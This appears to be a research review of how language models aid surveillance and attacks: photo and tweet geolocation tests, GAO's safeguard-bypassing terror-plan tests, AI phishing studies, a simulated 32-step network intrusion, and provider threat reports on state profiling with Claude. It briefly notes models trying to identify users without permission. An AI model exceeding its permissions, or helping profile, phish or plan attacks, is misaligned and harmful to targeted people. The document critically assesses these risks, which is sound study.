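*Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?* (Postma and Ramalho, 2026), a study for the open-source investigation group Bellingcat, tested Anthropic's claim on 52 photographs that had never appeared online, many of them deliberately difficult. Several models placed at least ten photographs (19%) within 1 km of the correct location, and the best placed more than half within 25 km. Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. The results are close to Anthropic's own, and the testers had no stake in Claude's performance.

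Postma and Ramalho draw a more cautious conclusion from them. They agree that, under specific conditions, models can narrow down an area faster than a person could. But no model was close to perfect at finding the exact spot, and they think people still need to check the answer, especially where a military might act on it.

Other studies also find that models get the country right much more often than the city. In *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's o1 named the right country for 85% of Street View images and the right city for 14%. A year later, the models that Mukherjee and colleagues tested named the right country 52 to 81% of the time and the right city 14 to 50%.

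Models can get the town wrong by matching a distinctive feature to the wrong place. A 2025 Bellingcat test, republished by the investigative journalism network GIJN, included a photo of a Ferris wheel behind the beach at Noordwijk in the Netherlands. Most older models got the country right, but many took the wheel as a sign of another seaside town, Scheveningen. Anthropic reports a similar example from its own test, in which Mythos 5 correctly located a pub in Cape Town, while Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 fixed on a better-known pub with a similar name in New Zealand. Sonnet's final answer was Wellington, and Opus's was Melbourne.

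The studies differ on how often models locate a photo to within 1 km, apparently mostly because they use different photos. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports rates of up to 49% for street-level images, twice Mythos Preview's rate on Flickr photos a year later. Results for Google's open-weight Gemma 3 27B show how much the choice of photos can matter. According to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Find Your Location Using A Photo Without GPS Data, Tags?*, the security company McAfee found that this model named the right city and country for 87% of 21,236 travel photos. When Mukherjee and colleagues showed it four views from a random point in a city, it named the city 13% of the time. The travel photos were probably easier to place because travellers photograph landmarks. McAfee also has a commercial interest in its finding, since it sells protection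 against the scams it warns of.

For Lind, the most relevant photos would be the ordinary ones she takes for friends. *Doxing via the Lens* (2025) argues that standard test sets underestimate the risk to privacy because they largely leave out selfies and everyday pictures from private spaces. In 澎湃新闻's *明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026), fact-checkers at the Shanghai news outlet gave models ten pictures from colleagues' phones and let them search the web. ChatGPT placed six within 1 km, and its median error across the ten was 0.39 km. Gemini's median error was 259 km, and it mistook a street beside the Los Angeles Hall of Justice for one in Japan, although the fact-checkers had rated that photo the easiest of the ten. They ran the test only once and warn against drawing strong conclusions from it. With so few photos, ChatGPT's six out of ten is compatible with a true success rate of about 26 to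 88%.

### Finding a home from a week of tweets

People also reveal through their writing where they live. Anthropic tested this with GeoText, a collection of tweets from 2010, each tagged with the coordinates it was sent from. The models received one user's posts from a single week, with every username replaced by an identifier, and had to locate the user's home. Anthropic defined home as the centre of the small cluster of points from which the user sent the most messages, though for some people this may be an office or a college. It kept only the 1,697 users in the test portion who had such a cluster.

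The collection has been public since 2010, so the models might have memorised users' locations from it during training. To check, Anthropic gave each model only the collection's identifiers for a separate set of 185 users, without their posts. The models' median errors ranged from 800 to 2,000 km, worse than the 677 km median error from answering "New York City" for every user. This makes simple recall unlikely, though the check would miss a model that could recognise a user's tweets without having memorised the identifier.

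The models also had a search tool, which could have let them look up the answers. A monitor blocked any search that contained an identifier or copied a run of words from a post, and Anthropic checked the search logs and found no attempts to retrieve the collection.

With search, the three strongest Claude models had median errors between 20.1 km (Mythos Preview) and 21.7 km (Opus 5), while Sonnet 5's was 31.3 km. The two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, had median errors of 26.4 km and 31.0 km. Always guessing New York gave a median error of 727 km.

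These medians are lower than those for photographs, but the models came within 1 km much less often. A week of posts usually reveals the city where someone lives, but seldom the street. For 135 users, or 8% of the total, at least one of the six models reliably came within 1 km, so no single model can have done better than 8%, compared with Mythos Preview's 23.7% on photographs.

Anthropic looked at how the models had located the 135 users. In 95 cases, the user had named a hall of residence, a venue, a street or a postcode. Another 17 had revealed where they lived less directly, through slang, local radio stations, transit lines or sports teams. The company judged the other 23 to be mostly lucky guesses, in which a model worked out the city and answered with its centre, and the user happened to live nearby. Excluding those 23, the models located 6.6% of all users (112 people), and only 1%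 from indirect clues.

### How far open-weight models lag

Kimi K3 did worse than the best Claude model on each of Anthropic's tests, but usually not by much. It placed 16.7% of photos within 1 km of the correct location, compared with 23.7% for the Claude model, and its median error when locating users from tweets was about 6 km larger. It was clearly weaker at linking accounts when the people behind them were careful. It may have had less information to work with on the tweets, because searching was optional and it searched for only 57% of users, while the Claude models searched for more than 99%.

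Independent comparisons show similar results, with some large exceptions. *Where on Earth?* (October 2025) found "a narrow but existing gap" between closed and open-weight models at locating images. *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with Qwen-3-VL-30B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. On one standard set of photos, GPT-5.2 placed 32.6% within 10 km of the correct location and Qwen placed 31.0%. On another set, the figures were 13.5% and 1.4%. An open model that nearly matches a closed one on a familiar benchmark may therefore do much worse than it on other photos.

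*GeoContext* (2026) tested an easier task in which the model also receives a reference point near the true location. Opus 5 came within 1 km in 52.6% of cases, two open-weight Qwen models in 31 to 33%, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a low-cost closed model, in 25.0%. The smaller Qwen model did almost as well as the larger one, which is nearly thirty times its size. It has 8 billion parameters, few enough to run on a good home computer.

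The gap matters less if the actors weren't using the best models. The misuse described in Anthropic's *threat intelligence report september 2026* (2026) involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models and, with one exception, no Mythos or Fable class models. K3 matched or beat Sonnet 5 on nearly every measure in the linking and location tests. If Anthropic bans a contractor who uses Sonnet, he can probably switch to K3 with little loss of capability, provided he has the hardware to run it or finds a company that will host it.

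### What the tests leave out

None of these tests involves tracking someone over time. A photo can show where Lind was when she took it, and her posts can suggest where she lives, but the contractor also needs to know when she will be at a given place, such as the café on Thursday morning. Anthropic says its tests mostly resemble searching large cities for people to monitor further, rather than locating someone in near real time on a thinly populated battlefield, which it leaves to future research.

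The tests also include few targets who take precautions. Anthropic could check its answers only because the Flickr and Twitter users had published their coordinates, so these users were not hiding their location. Someone who is hiding can leave out the street names and halls of residence that gave away 95 of the Twitter users. Slang or local references might still reveal where some of these people are, but the only direct evidence for this is the 17 users whom the models located that way. The hard linking tasks do include people who take precautions, but those people are invented.

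Other omissions bias the results downward. Anthropic gave the models no tools for the photographs, whereas real investigators would use every tool they had. *GEO-Detective* (2025) describes an agent that works through a photo in several steps with tools. The agent was more accurate on difficult images and cut the share of "unknown" answers by more than half. Seeing more of a place also helps. When Mukherjee and colleagues let Gemini 3.0 Flash move around instead of giving it eight fixed views, its median error fell from 84 km to 5 km, though more than eight actions brought no meaningful further gain.

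Anthropic suspects that its privacy restrictions held the models back on the tweets. It expects them to do better with unrestricted search, permission to identify users and several rounds to build a file on each one, and thinks the gap between strong and weak models might then widen. Models regularly tried to identify the users even without permission. Anthropic has not run the unrestricted version and says it wants to be cautious about whether to do so.

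Repeated attempts to locate one person could be much more effective than a single attempt. Suppose Lind has posted ten photos from around her neighbourhood, and a model has a 23.7% chance of placing each one within 1 km. If the chances are independent, the model has a 93% chance of getting at least one right and a 73% chance of getting at least two. Two correct guesses would fall close together, while the wrong ones would probably be scattered, so the contractor could see which to trust. In practice the chances aren't independent. If her neighbourhood looks like many others, the model may fail on all ten photos, or place several of them in the same wrong town, which would make a false location look confirmed.

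## Tests of planning: attack plans, tailored phishing and simulated intrusions

Once the contractor knows who Marta Lind is and where she spends her Thursdays, he might draw up an attack plan, send her an email that tempts her to click on a link, or break into her newspaper's computer network. Researchers have tested AI systems on all three. Experts grade written plans by reading them, which doesn't show whether they would work. Tests of phishing emails measure how real people respond. A simulated break-in shows whether a model can complete a long sequence of actions, though only on a network that the testers built.

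### Attack plans from four chatbots

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested whether popular chatbots would help someone plan a terrorist attack. In under 12 hours, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok each produced information that an attacker could use, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, the GAO report released that November.

MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that GAO randomly assigned two of the chatbots to plan a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and two to plan an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. GAO tested each chatbot once. The requests triggered safeguards on all four, but the investigators bypassed them with techniques that GAO describes as common. GAO has not published its prompts or revealed which chatbot produced which plan. The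 versions tested were Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026).

GAO's own staff judged the plans, using research, site visits and interviews with experts. Kevin Walsh, GAO's director of IT and cybersecurity audits, said in Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026) that a bomb squad commander had confirmed the explosives would detonate. GAO called the plans "largely viable", but according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), it assessed whether the information could help someone plan an attack, not whether the attack would succeed. GAO also modified some checks for safety and left some instructions untested.

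The staff found that one plan proposed a date that didn't match the event it relied on, and that other answers included inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers. Walsh told Cybernews that the two bombing plans contained no hallucinations (false details invented by the model), but the wrong date seems to have been in one of them. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that only two of the four plans gave exact dates, and Homeland Security Newswire reports that both bombing plans did. Walsh may have been referring only to the instructions for the explosives.

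It is also unclear how much of each plan came from the chatbot. MeriTalk reports that the investigators assembled the plans from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI complained that GAO had not consistently separated ChatGPT's contributions from the rest, and GAO responded by referring OpenAI to the report's methodology. Professional investigators know what a plan needs to contain and can recognise a useless answer. GAO says the time needed could vary with the user's experience, so a novice might take much longer than 12 hours or fail.

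Nobody attempted the same tasks without AI, and Anthropic objected that GAO therefore had no measure of uplift. GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new, so any uplift would have come mainly from finding and combining it faster. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any speed advantage was outside the investigation's scope. Yet GAO claims in its summary that the chatbots produced viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months".

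The test gives much better evidence about the safeguards, which failed on all four chatbots. Anthropic doesn't dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, according to WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026). FedScoop reports that OpenAI examined 325 of ChatGPT's responses and judged that three fell short of its policies. That is less than 1%, but a user who can keep asking needs only a few lapses. If every request had an independent 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, 325 requests would have a 96% chance of producing at least one. OpenAI says its newer GPT-6 Astra model refused the prompts behind the three responses, though GAO has not verified this.

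The companies didn't reliably stop the investigators during the tests. IBTimes UK reports that one company suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO couldn't tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors.

A plan also leaves most of the work undone. Walsh pointed out to Cybernews that a chatbot can't go to the store for its user. GAO did not go beyond making a plan, but former Boko Haram members interviewed for Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026) describe using chatbots in real operations.

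### Plans made with and without a language model

An older study by the American research institute RAND did include a comparison without AI. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) tested whether language models improved people's plans for a biological attack. About a dozen teams of three played the attackers. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had a language model. Each person could spend up to 80 hours on the task over seven weeks. The teams couldn't use printed material or the dark web, though a real attacker probably could.

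Experts scored the plans' biological and operational feasibility on a nine-point scale. Plans made with a language model scored 0.22 points lower on average than plans made with the internet alone, according to the training company AI CERTs. Teams using one of the two models scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams, and teams using the other scored 0.56 points lower. RAND concluded that the language models of the time did not measurably change the risk of such an attack.

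The p-value for the overall difference was 0.64, meaning that if the models had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, 64% of the time. By a rough calculation from that p-value, the true effect plausibly ranges from a little over one point worse to about three-quarters of a point better. The study therefore makes a very large benefit unlikely but doesn't rule out a modest one.

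The results also depended on who was in each team, a weakness that RAND acknowledges and a forum post, *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, also notes. AI CERTs reports that the highest score went to a team that specialised in getting round models' safeguards. Because there was only one such team, it is impossible to know whether its members' skill with language models helped them or whether they would have planned well anyway.

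No team produced a workable plan (DailyAI, 2024). A biological attack may have been so far beyond these teams that a model could have helped considerably with some parts without making the whole plan much more feasible. Mouton warned that later models might be able to provide the knowledge that the models of the time could not.

GAO's findings are consistent with RAND's because the two studies tested different things. GAO tested models that were more than two years newer, on attacks that are technically much simpler, and counted a plan as a success if it was largely viable. RAND measured how much having a model improved a team's plans. Repeating RAND's comparison with a current model would give a better estimate of uplift today, if the experts scored the plans without knowing which teams had used the model. The study would also need many more teams than RAND's, because differences between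 people can easily hide the model's effect.

### Emails that people actually received

A phishing email is easier to score than a plan because the recipient either clicks the link or doesn't. Phishing emails try to trick people into giving up passwords or other access, and spear phishing tailors the message to one recipient. The contractor might pose as a worried mine employee and email Lind a link to documents.

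In 2024, Fred Heiding, Simon Lermen and colleagues tested tailored phishing emails on 101 people. Their automated tool searched for information about each target, compiled a profile and wrote an email based on it. The researchers compared these emails with ones written by human experts, ones written by AI with some human involvement, and a control group of arbitrary phishing emails.

| Type of email | Recipients who clicked |
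|---|---|
| Arbitrary phishing email (control) | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written by AI, fully automated | 54% |
| Written by AI with human involvement | 56% |

If the groups were about equal in size, each had around 25 people. That is enough to show that the tailored emails did much better than the control emails, but not that the AI was as good as the experts, because with groups this small the true click rates could differ by more than 25 percentage points in either direction. The two-point gain from human involvement is equivalent to less than one additional person clicking.

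The control group also doesn't isolate the effect of profiling. The AI's emails differed from the arbitrary ones in subject, style and use of personal details, and any of these could have attracted more clicks. The study therefore shows only that the complete automated process worked. A stricter test would have the same model write some emails using a profile of the recipient and others without one.

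The information the tool gathered was accurate and useful in 88% of cases, and the profile was inaccurate for 4% of the participants. An error matters much less to an attacker who is sending a phishing email than to one who is trying to identify someone. If the contractor wrongly believes that Lind once worked in Chile, Lind may ignore his email, and he can try again with a different story.

Writing to several people also makes a modest click rate useful to an attacker. If the contractor emails five people at Lind's newspaper, and each has an independent 54% chance of clicking, there is a 98% chance that at least one will click. At the control emails' rate of 12%, the chance is 47%. The real chances would probably be lower, because a journalist who notices a suspicious email may warn the others.

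The researchers also estimated that automation could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable when the audience is large enough. The comparison with human experts matters most here because a model that writes emails only as well as an expert is still useful to an attacker if it can write to thousands of people whom no expert would have had time to research.

In 2025 Heiding and Lermen sent phishing emails written by chatbots to 108 older volunteers, and 11% fell for them. The rate in the earlier study was 54%, but the participants and emails were different, so the lower rate doesn't show that AI phishing became less effective. Measuring what the AI added would require sending similar people emails written without it.

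### A vendor's demonstration

A security company's exercise shows how quickly someone can produce tailored phishing material, but not whether the material works. TrendAI's *From LinkedIn to Tailored Attack in 30 Minutes* describes a tool that collects the public LinkedIn posts and pictures of a company's leaders, infers who ranks above whom, and profiles each person. It then suggests topics that would interest them and drafts emails that mention their work, events and the subjects they post about. One researcher built the tool with an AI coding assistant in a little over 24 hours. Profiling a whole leadership team and preparing the phishing pages took less than 30 minutes.

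TrendAI is a business unit of the security firm Trend Micro, and its researchers used Trend Micro staff as examples. They could have checked the profiles with their colleagues, but they report no accuracy figures. They also don't report sending any emails, so there is no click rate or control group. They estimate that the process would once have taken many hours, but they didn't time anyone doing it by hand.

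TrendAI concludes that reconnaissance is no longer a bottleneck for targeted attacks. The exercise supports this only for people who post a lot about their work on LinkedIn, as executives often do. The company also sells protection against such attacks. Its speed figures are still plausible, because the tool mostly collects, summarises and drafts, and other experiments have shown that language models can do this quickly and cheaply.

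### A simulated attack in 32 steps

When someone clicks on a phishing link, an intruder may gain a foothold in the network, but he still has to get from there to whatever he wants. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. An agent has to explore the network and use what it finds in each system to gain access to the next. In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack in three of ten runs. In May it reported six completions in ten runs.

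These results are stronger evidence of planning than a written plan is, because the agent has to act on its decisions and deal with the consequences. If it misunderstands the network at step 5, it may be stuck at step 12, however convincing its reasoning looked. The agent decides on its own which steps to take towards a target that the testers chose.

The simulated network, though, had no active defenders and lacked defensive tools that companies often use, and the agent faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm. The result shows that a model can take over a weakly defended network once it has access, but not that it could do so while security staff were trying to stop it.

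The improvement between April and May is also uncertain, because there were only ten runs each time. Three completions are compatible with a true success rate of about 7 to 65%, and six with a rate of about 26 to 88%. If the true rate was the same both times, chance alone would produce a gap of at least three completions about 37% of the time, given that nine of the 20 runs succeeded.

### How reliable each step has to be

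A long attack is difficult partly because small failure rates add up. Suppose that an agent has the same chance *p* of completing each step, that success at one step doesn't affect the next, and that a single failure ends the attack. Its chance of completing all 32 steps is then

P(all 32 steps) = p³²

The 32nd root of the share of completed runs gives the success rate at each step. That rate is about 96.3% for three completions in ten (0.3^(1/32)) and about 98.4% for six in ten (0.6^(1/32)). On these assumptions, the completion rate doubled when the success rate at each step rose by only about two percentage points, although this more than halved the per-step failure rate, from 3.7% to 1.6%.

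| Success at each step | Chance of completing 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 96.3% | 30% |
| 98.4% | 60% |
| 99% | 72% |
| 99.9% | 97% |

An agent that gets 90% of steps right would look competent to anyone watching it for a few minutes, but it would almost never finish the attack. Raising the per-step success rate from 95% to 99% almost quadruples the completion rate. Modest progress on single steps can therefore take completed long attacks from rare to routine quite suddenly.

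But the steps in a real attack are unlikely to be equally hard. Suppose an agent almost always completes 31 of the steps but has only a 30% chance of completing the remaining one. It will also complete about three runs in ten, so the number of completed runs can't distinguish it from an agent that succeeds about 96% of the time at every step.

The difference affects what to expect from longer attacks. If every step has a 96.3% chance of success, doubling the attack to 64 steps reduces the completion rate from 30% to 9%. If one hard step causes nearly all the failures, and the extra steps are easy, the rate stays near 30%. In that case, a model might also improve more quickly, because learning to do the hard step could greatly increase the completion rate without any general gain in reliability. A record of where each run failed would help to show which description is more accurate.

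### Retries and recovery

An agent can also keep going after a failure, so the assumption that one failure ends the attack is wrong. If a password doesn't work, the agent can try another, look for a different way in, or search for information it missed. The 96% and 98% figures therefore describe how often the agent eventually gets past a step, including after failed attempts.

A hypothetical agent that succeeds in 80% of its attempts at any step would complete all 32 steps in fewer than one in a thousand runs if it got only one attempt per step. If it can recognise a failure and try once more, its chance of getting past each step rises to 96%, and it completes 27% of runs, close to the result from April. With a third attempt, it gets past each step 99.2% of the time and completes 77% of runs, even though its success rate on any single attempt is still 80%.

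Retries help less if the agent keeps making the same mistake. An agent that has misunderstood how a system works may try ten variations of an approach that can't succeed. An early mistake can also cause later ones, for example if the agent records a wrong password and relies on it for hours. Because the steps may not be independent, a long attack can be easier than the simple formula predicts if the agent recovers from its mistakes, or harder if its misunderstandings persist.

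Retries also work only if nobody notices the failures, which is why the missing defenders matter so much. The table shows how the same invented agent, with up to three attempts per step, would do if each failed attempt carried some risk that defenders would notice and shut it out.

| Chance that a failure ends the attack | Chance of getting past each step | Chance of completing 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
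| 0% | 99.2% | 77% |
| 10% | 97.0% | 38% |
| 25% | 93.8% | 13% |
| 50% | 88.8% | 2% |

Even defenders who notice only one failure in ten would halve the agent's chance of success. The real effect could be larger, because defenders can also notice successful steps, such as a user account opening systems it has never used, or smaller, because an agent may act more cautiously when there are signs of monitoring. The institute's two results don't show which is more likely, since its agents had no reason to avoid detection.

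A 30% success rate is more useful to an attacker who can choose among many targets than to one who needs a specific target. A criminal who will take money from any company can attack ten weakly defended ones and, if the attempts are independent, has a 97% chance of getting into at least one. The contractor targeting Lind needs to get into one particular newspaper. If his agent fails and the newspaper's staff notice, they may change the passwords and warn her, which would make a second attempt harder.

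## Surveillance operations that AI providers found on their own platforms

AI providers have found people using their models to profile real targets. The fullest public account is Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, which describes state bodies, contractors and a commercial surveillance firm using Claude to monitor and profile people. Anthropic gives each actor a GTG (Generative Threat Group) number. In most of the cases, people decided whom to pursue and used Claude for analysis, translation or engineering.

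### An attempt to recruit informants in Syria

One operator, working in Chinese, used Claude to find people who might have access to Uyghur units in Syria's new army and to try to recruit them as paid informants (GTG-14010). The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang in western China, and the Chinese government designates these units as terrorists.

The operator first used software separate from Claude to copy messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude turned the messages into structured records in Chinese, matched identities across platforms and mapped who knew whom. It also profiled individuals by what might make them open to an approach, such as money trouble, separation from their families or disillusionment with their cause. The operator singled out people with relatives still in Xinjiang. Anthropic points out that nobody could use those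 relatives as leverage without the help of China's domestic security services.

Claude then scored the candidates for how approachable they seemed and drafted messages in Syrian Arabic, which the operator didn't speak. Over several days, it translated replies as they arrived and advised the operator on the conversations. It also played the role of an Arabic-speaking consultant and checked the messages for dialect, military vocabulary and psychological effect. Finally, it formatted the results, which Anthropic suspects was for a handover to a case officer, the intelligence officer who manages informants.

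The replies show that the operator reached real people, but Anthropic doesn't report that any of them took money or passed on information. Anthropic calls the outreach credible. The operator had little way to judge that, because the model used as a consultant to approve the Arabic had also written it. The model could have written a phrase that a Syrian would find odd and then missed it in review.

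The human operator chose the Uyghur units as the subject, collected the messages and offered the payments. Without Claude, the operation would have needed an Arabic speaker and probably an analyst. A state security service can usually find such people more easily than a small firm can. Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security. The operator also drafted bids to supply surveillance platforms to government offices, and planned to discredit Uyghur journalists abroad through mass complaints to online platforms and networks of automated accounts.

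### Profiles built from a list of names

An Iran-linked operator (GTG-30004) built a harness, which is software that passes tasks to a model and connects it to tools, and used Claude to run it. The operator used the harness to add open-source information to its existing list of targets and to profile hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora, both inside and outside government. The operator also targeted Jewish diaspora organisations.

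Anthropic describes Claude as orchestrating this work, which suggests the third degree of autonomy, where the AI directs the inquiry. But the harness may have run the same fixed searches on every name, in which case Claude was only carrying out steps the operator had chosen. Anthropic's short account does not make clear which happened.

Starting from a name avoids having to identify who is behind a pseudonymous account, but a system that looks up a common name may combine facts about several people who share it. The resulting profile can be detailed yet describe no real person.

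Profiling 500 people would cost about $300 and take a little over four hours at the rates Du and colleagues measured for Twitter users. The Iranian operator may have spent more on each person, since the harness searched for several kinds of information, but a state could easily have afforded it.

Anthropic doesn't report how accurate the profiles were, who received them or whether anyone acted on them. The operator also used Claude to disguise malware that steals login details. Anthropic treats the profiling and the malware as separate lines of work, though the profiles could have helped the operator choose or deceive the malware's victims.

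### Dossiers on religious leaders and reports on protests

A group of accounts in China (GTG-14020) compiled dossiers on Catholic cardinals across Asia, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhists, and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese state calls an "evil cult". The targets included public figures and private citizens, such as a teacher at a college affiliated with Falun Gong.

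The operator gave Claude source material in several languages, and Claude translated and summarised it to fit fixed templates. Each template covered the target's activities relating to China, any scandals, and a *zhuashou*, or "grab handle", something officials could use as leverage. The operator also collected birth dates, immigration dates and social media accounts, along with floor plans of religious buildings.

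Anthropic believes that a single operator ran four streams of this work at once. The widely repeated figure of thousands of investigations a month comes from Anthropic's summary of trends. Its description of the case gives no count and doesn't define "investigation", so a page of public facts about a cardinal and a long inquiry into a private citizen might each count as one.

Three other users (GTG-14021) worked on what the Chinese party-state calls "stability maintenance", the suppression of unrest and dissent. Anthropic traces them to a city's cyber police, a local state security bureau and a police academy student.

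The cyber police unit used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to collect online material, query a government surveillance database and send daily reports to supervisors. The accounts it followed included "Teacher Li Is Not Your Teacher", which publishes protest footage and censored news from China. The student had Claude write guidance naming ten private citizens as targets for "control". "Control" could mean stopping them from filing a petition, summoning them for coercive questioning or closely monitoring their movements and messages.

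The state security bureau used Claude for daily briefings on dissidents and human rights groups abroad, and turned the procedure into a manual for colleagues. It also asked where these dissidents and groups would gather, including the meeting point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. It made similar requests about Uyghur cultural events in Turkey and film screenings of the Oslo Freedom Forum, a human rights conference.

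Anthropic calls these venue reports "pre-operational", meaning that they are used to scout a place before an operation, but it doesn't report that any operation followed. Finding the route of a march takes little skill, because organisers usually publish it so that people can join. But the reports also give the time when a person will be at a particular place, which the location tests didn't cover. An agency that knows who usually marches can send someone to photograph them.

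### Mali's interception platform

A consultant probably based in Bamako used Claude to build a surveillance platform called Lakana 360 for Mali's state intelligence service (GTG-50027). It covers all three national mobile operators and about 25 million SIM cards. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It also recognises the same voice on different SIM cards, flags people who use encryption, infers secret meetings and matches people against the national biometric register.

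An intelligence officer can enter any phone number, and a language model will write a dossier on it. Malian law requires a court order before certain surveillance records can be disclosed. At the consultant's request, the dossier component's warrant check is off by default, and the platform can keep its data indefinitely.

Claude wrote the software, and language models on the intelligence service's own computers write the dossiers. Anthropic's wording is confusing on this point. It says in one sentence, which PressAfrik's *Mali : Anthropic dénonce l'utilisation de l'IA Claude* (2026) repeats in French, that the consultant directed Claude to generate dossiers on any phone number. Elsewhere it says that Claude designed the software and that the platform runs entirely on local models. The consultant probably had Claude program the feature that produces the dossiers.

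The division of labour also explains why banning the consultant stopped the engineering work but not the platform, which the intelligence service has already deployed. The effect is clearer here than in most of the cases because a new system now exists. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented detentions and abductions of opposition figures and journalists by Malian security services. Anthropic doesn't connect any of these incidents to Lakana 360, and it doesn't report how many dossiers the platform has produced or how accurate they are.

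Even good software could make many errors. If it wrongly inferred a secret meeting for one SIM card in 10,000, it would place 2,500 SIM cards under suspicion. Many people regularly spend time near a stranger's phone, on a bus or in a market, and an officer who looks only at the dossier may not be able to tell this from a meeting.

Governments can also buy such systems from commercial vendors, so Claude may have replaced a supplier rather than made the surveillance possible. But a government that needs only one consultant can avoid a vendor's price and any conditions the vendor would set.

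### Other surveillance and dossier cases

Anthropic describes seven further operations that profiled people or monitored groups. Some were mainly influence operations or hacking campaigns that included profiling.

| Operation | What Claude did | What people did | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial platform tied to the firm S2T (GTG-54009) | Sorted social media users in Iran and the Gulf by location, demographic group and politics | Supplied posts in batches of about 25 and asked for set categories | Pilot stage, with no evidence that later stages reached real targets |
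| Two Iranian security units (GTG-34007) | Built surveillance tools and a front end for a case-management system; analysed tweets | Supplied data and used the tools | A unit member harvested identities from social networks in bulk |
| Iran-linked naval reconnaissance (GTG-30005) | Compiled handbooks for targeting US naval forces | Chose the subject and directed the collection | None reported |
| Chinese monitoring of news and dissent (GTG-14022) | Scored articles by political sensitivity and wrote briefings | Set the rules and terminology | None reported |
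| Operation linked to the Iranian exile group MEK (GTG-84006) | Profiled people in Iran and impersonated an activist | Chose whom to impersonate and approved content | Contacts talked with the impostor |
| Influence operation directed by the UAE (GTG-84002) | Profiled politicians, journalists and UN experts | Set the mission and ran the accounts | Unknown whether the files reached officials |
| Lone French-speaking hacker (GTG-50029) | Helped to program a search engine for leaked and stolen data | Gathered the data and published the service | Visitors could look up people tied to a political movement by name |

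The Iranian case-management system, Arman, keeps a file on each person with their national identity number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, plus a tab labelled "action". One of the two units claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year. The other unit distributed its identity-harvesting software as a browser extension for prayer times.

The naval handbooks show how much a model can collect from public sources. Claude helped compile a list of US personnel from captions on public military photographs, along with the transponder identifiers of ships and aircraft and a list of websites that exposed naval movements. Anthropic doesn't report whether this information was accurate or recent enough to use in an attack on a ship. The same account was also used to design parts of a domestic surveillance system that would combine number-plate recognition with mobile phone identifiers.

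The MEK operation is unusual because an opposition movement ran it, not a government. Its operators collected material from more than 500 social media channels and grouped people in Iran by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history. They had Claude read about 8,400 of an activist's posts to copy his style, then used Claude to hold live conversations with his contacts. They also used 51,944 archived messages to compile psychological dossiers on dozens of people. If the Iranian authorities obtained these files, they would learn whom to watch.

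In the UAE case, the operator profiled prominent journalists and 18 members of the European Parliament, and compiled dossiers on UN Special Rapporteurs who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan. Anthropic links the operation to UAE government officials with high confidence.

### Comparable cases from OpenAI

OpenAI has also found government-linked users who wanted help with surveillance. In October 2025 it reported that people connected to Chinese government entities had used ChatGPT for work that included profiling, according to IT Brew (2025).

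In June 2026 OpenAI described a China-linked influence operation whose members asked ChatGPT to propose a new surveillance system. CNA's *China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to help create fake Facebook personas, avoid detection* reports that the system would automatically collect "harmful" information from "key persons" on social media. The request shows what the operators wanted, but it isn't evidence that anyone built the system.

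In a case from February 2026, a Chinese law enforcement official regularly used ChatGPT to review and edit reports on "cyber special operations" that described an existing worldwide campaign to harass and silence China's critics, according to CyberScoop. The campaign ran thousands of fake social media accounts, which reported dissidents' accounts to the platforms, according to MLex's *OpenAI says it disrupted AI use in Chinese operation against Japanese PM* (2026).

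ChatGPT only edited the reports, while people and other tools did the work described in them. OpenAI called the campaign "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). If the reports are accurate, at least one large programme of repression still depended heavily on human labour in early 2026. At the religious affairs office, by contrast, one operator apparently did the work of a team.

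### Who chose the targets

Most of these cases fall within the first three degrees of autonomy. The official who had ChatGPT edit reports used it as an adviser. The operators who gave Claude source material and a template chose the steps it carried out. The Iranian harness may have gone further and let Claude direct the inquiry.

Anthropic's investigators found that people were still heavily involved in target selection in the hacking operations they studied. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that AI was making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient rather than fundamentally changing whom governments target. This fits the evidence about which groups are targeted, since Chinese agencies were watching Uyghurs, Tibetans and Falun Gong long before they had language models.

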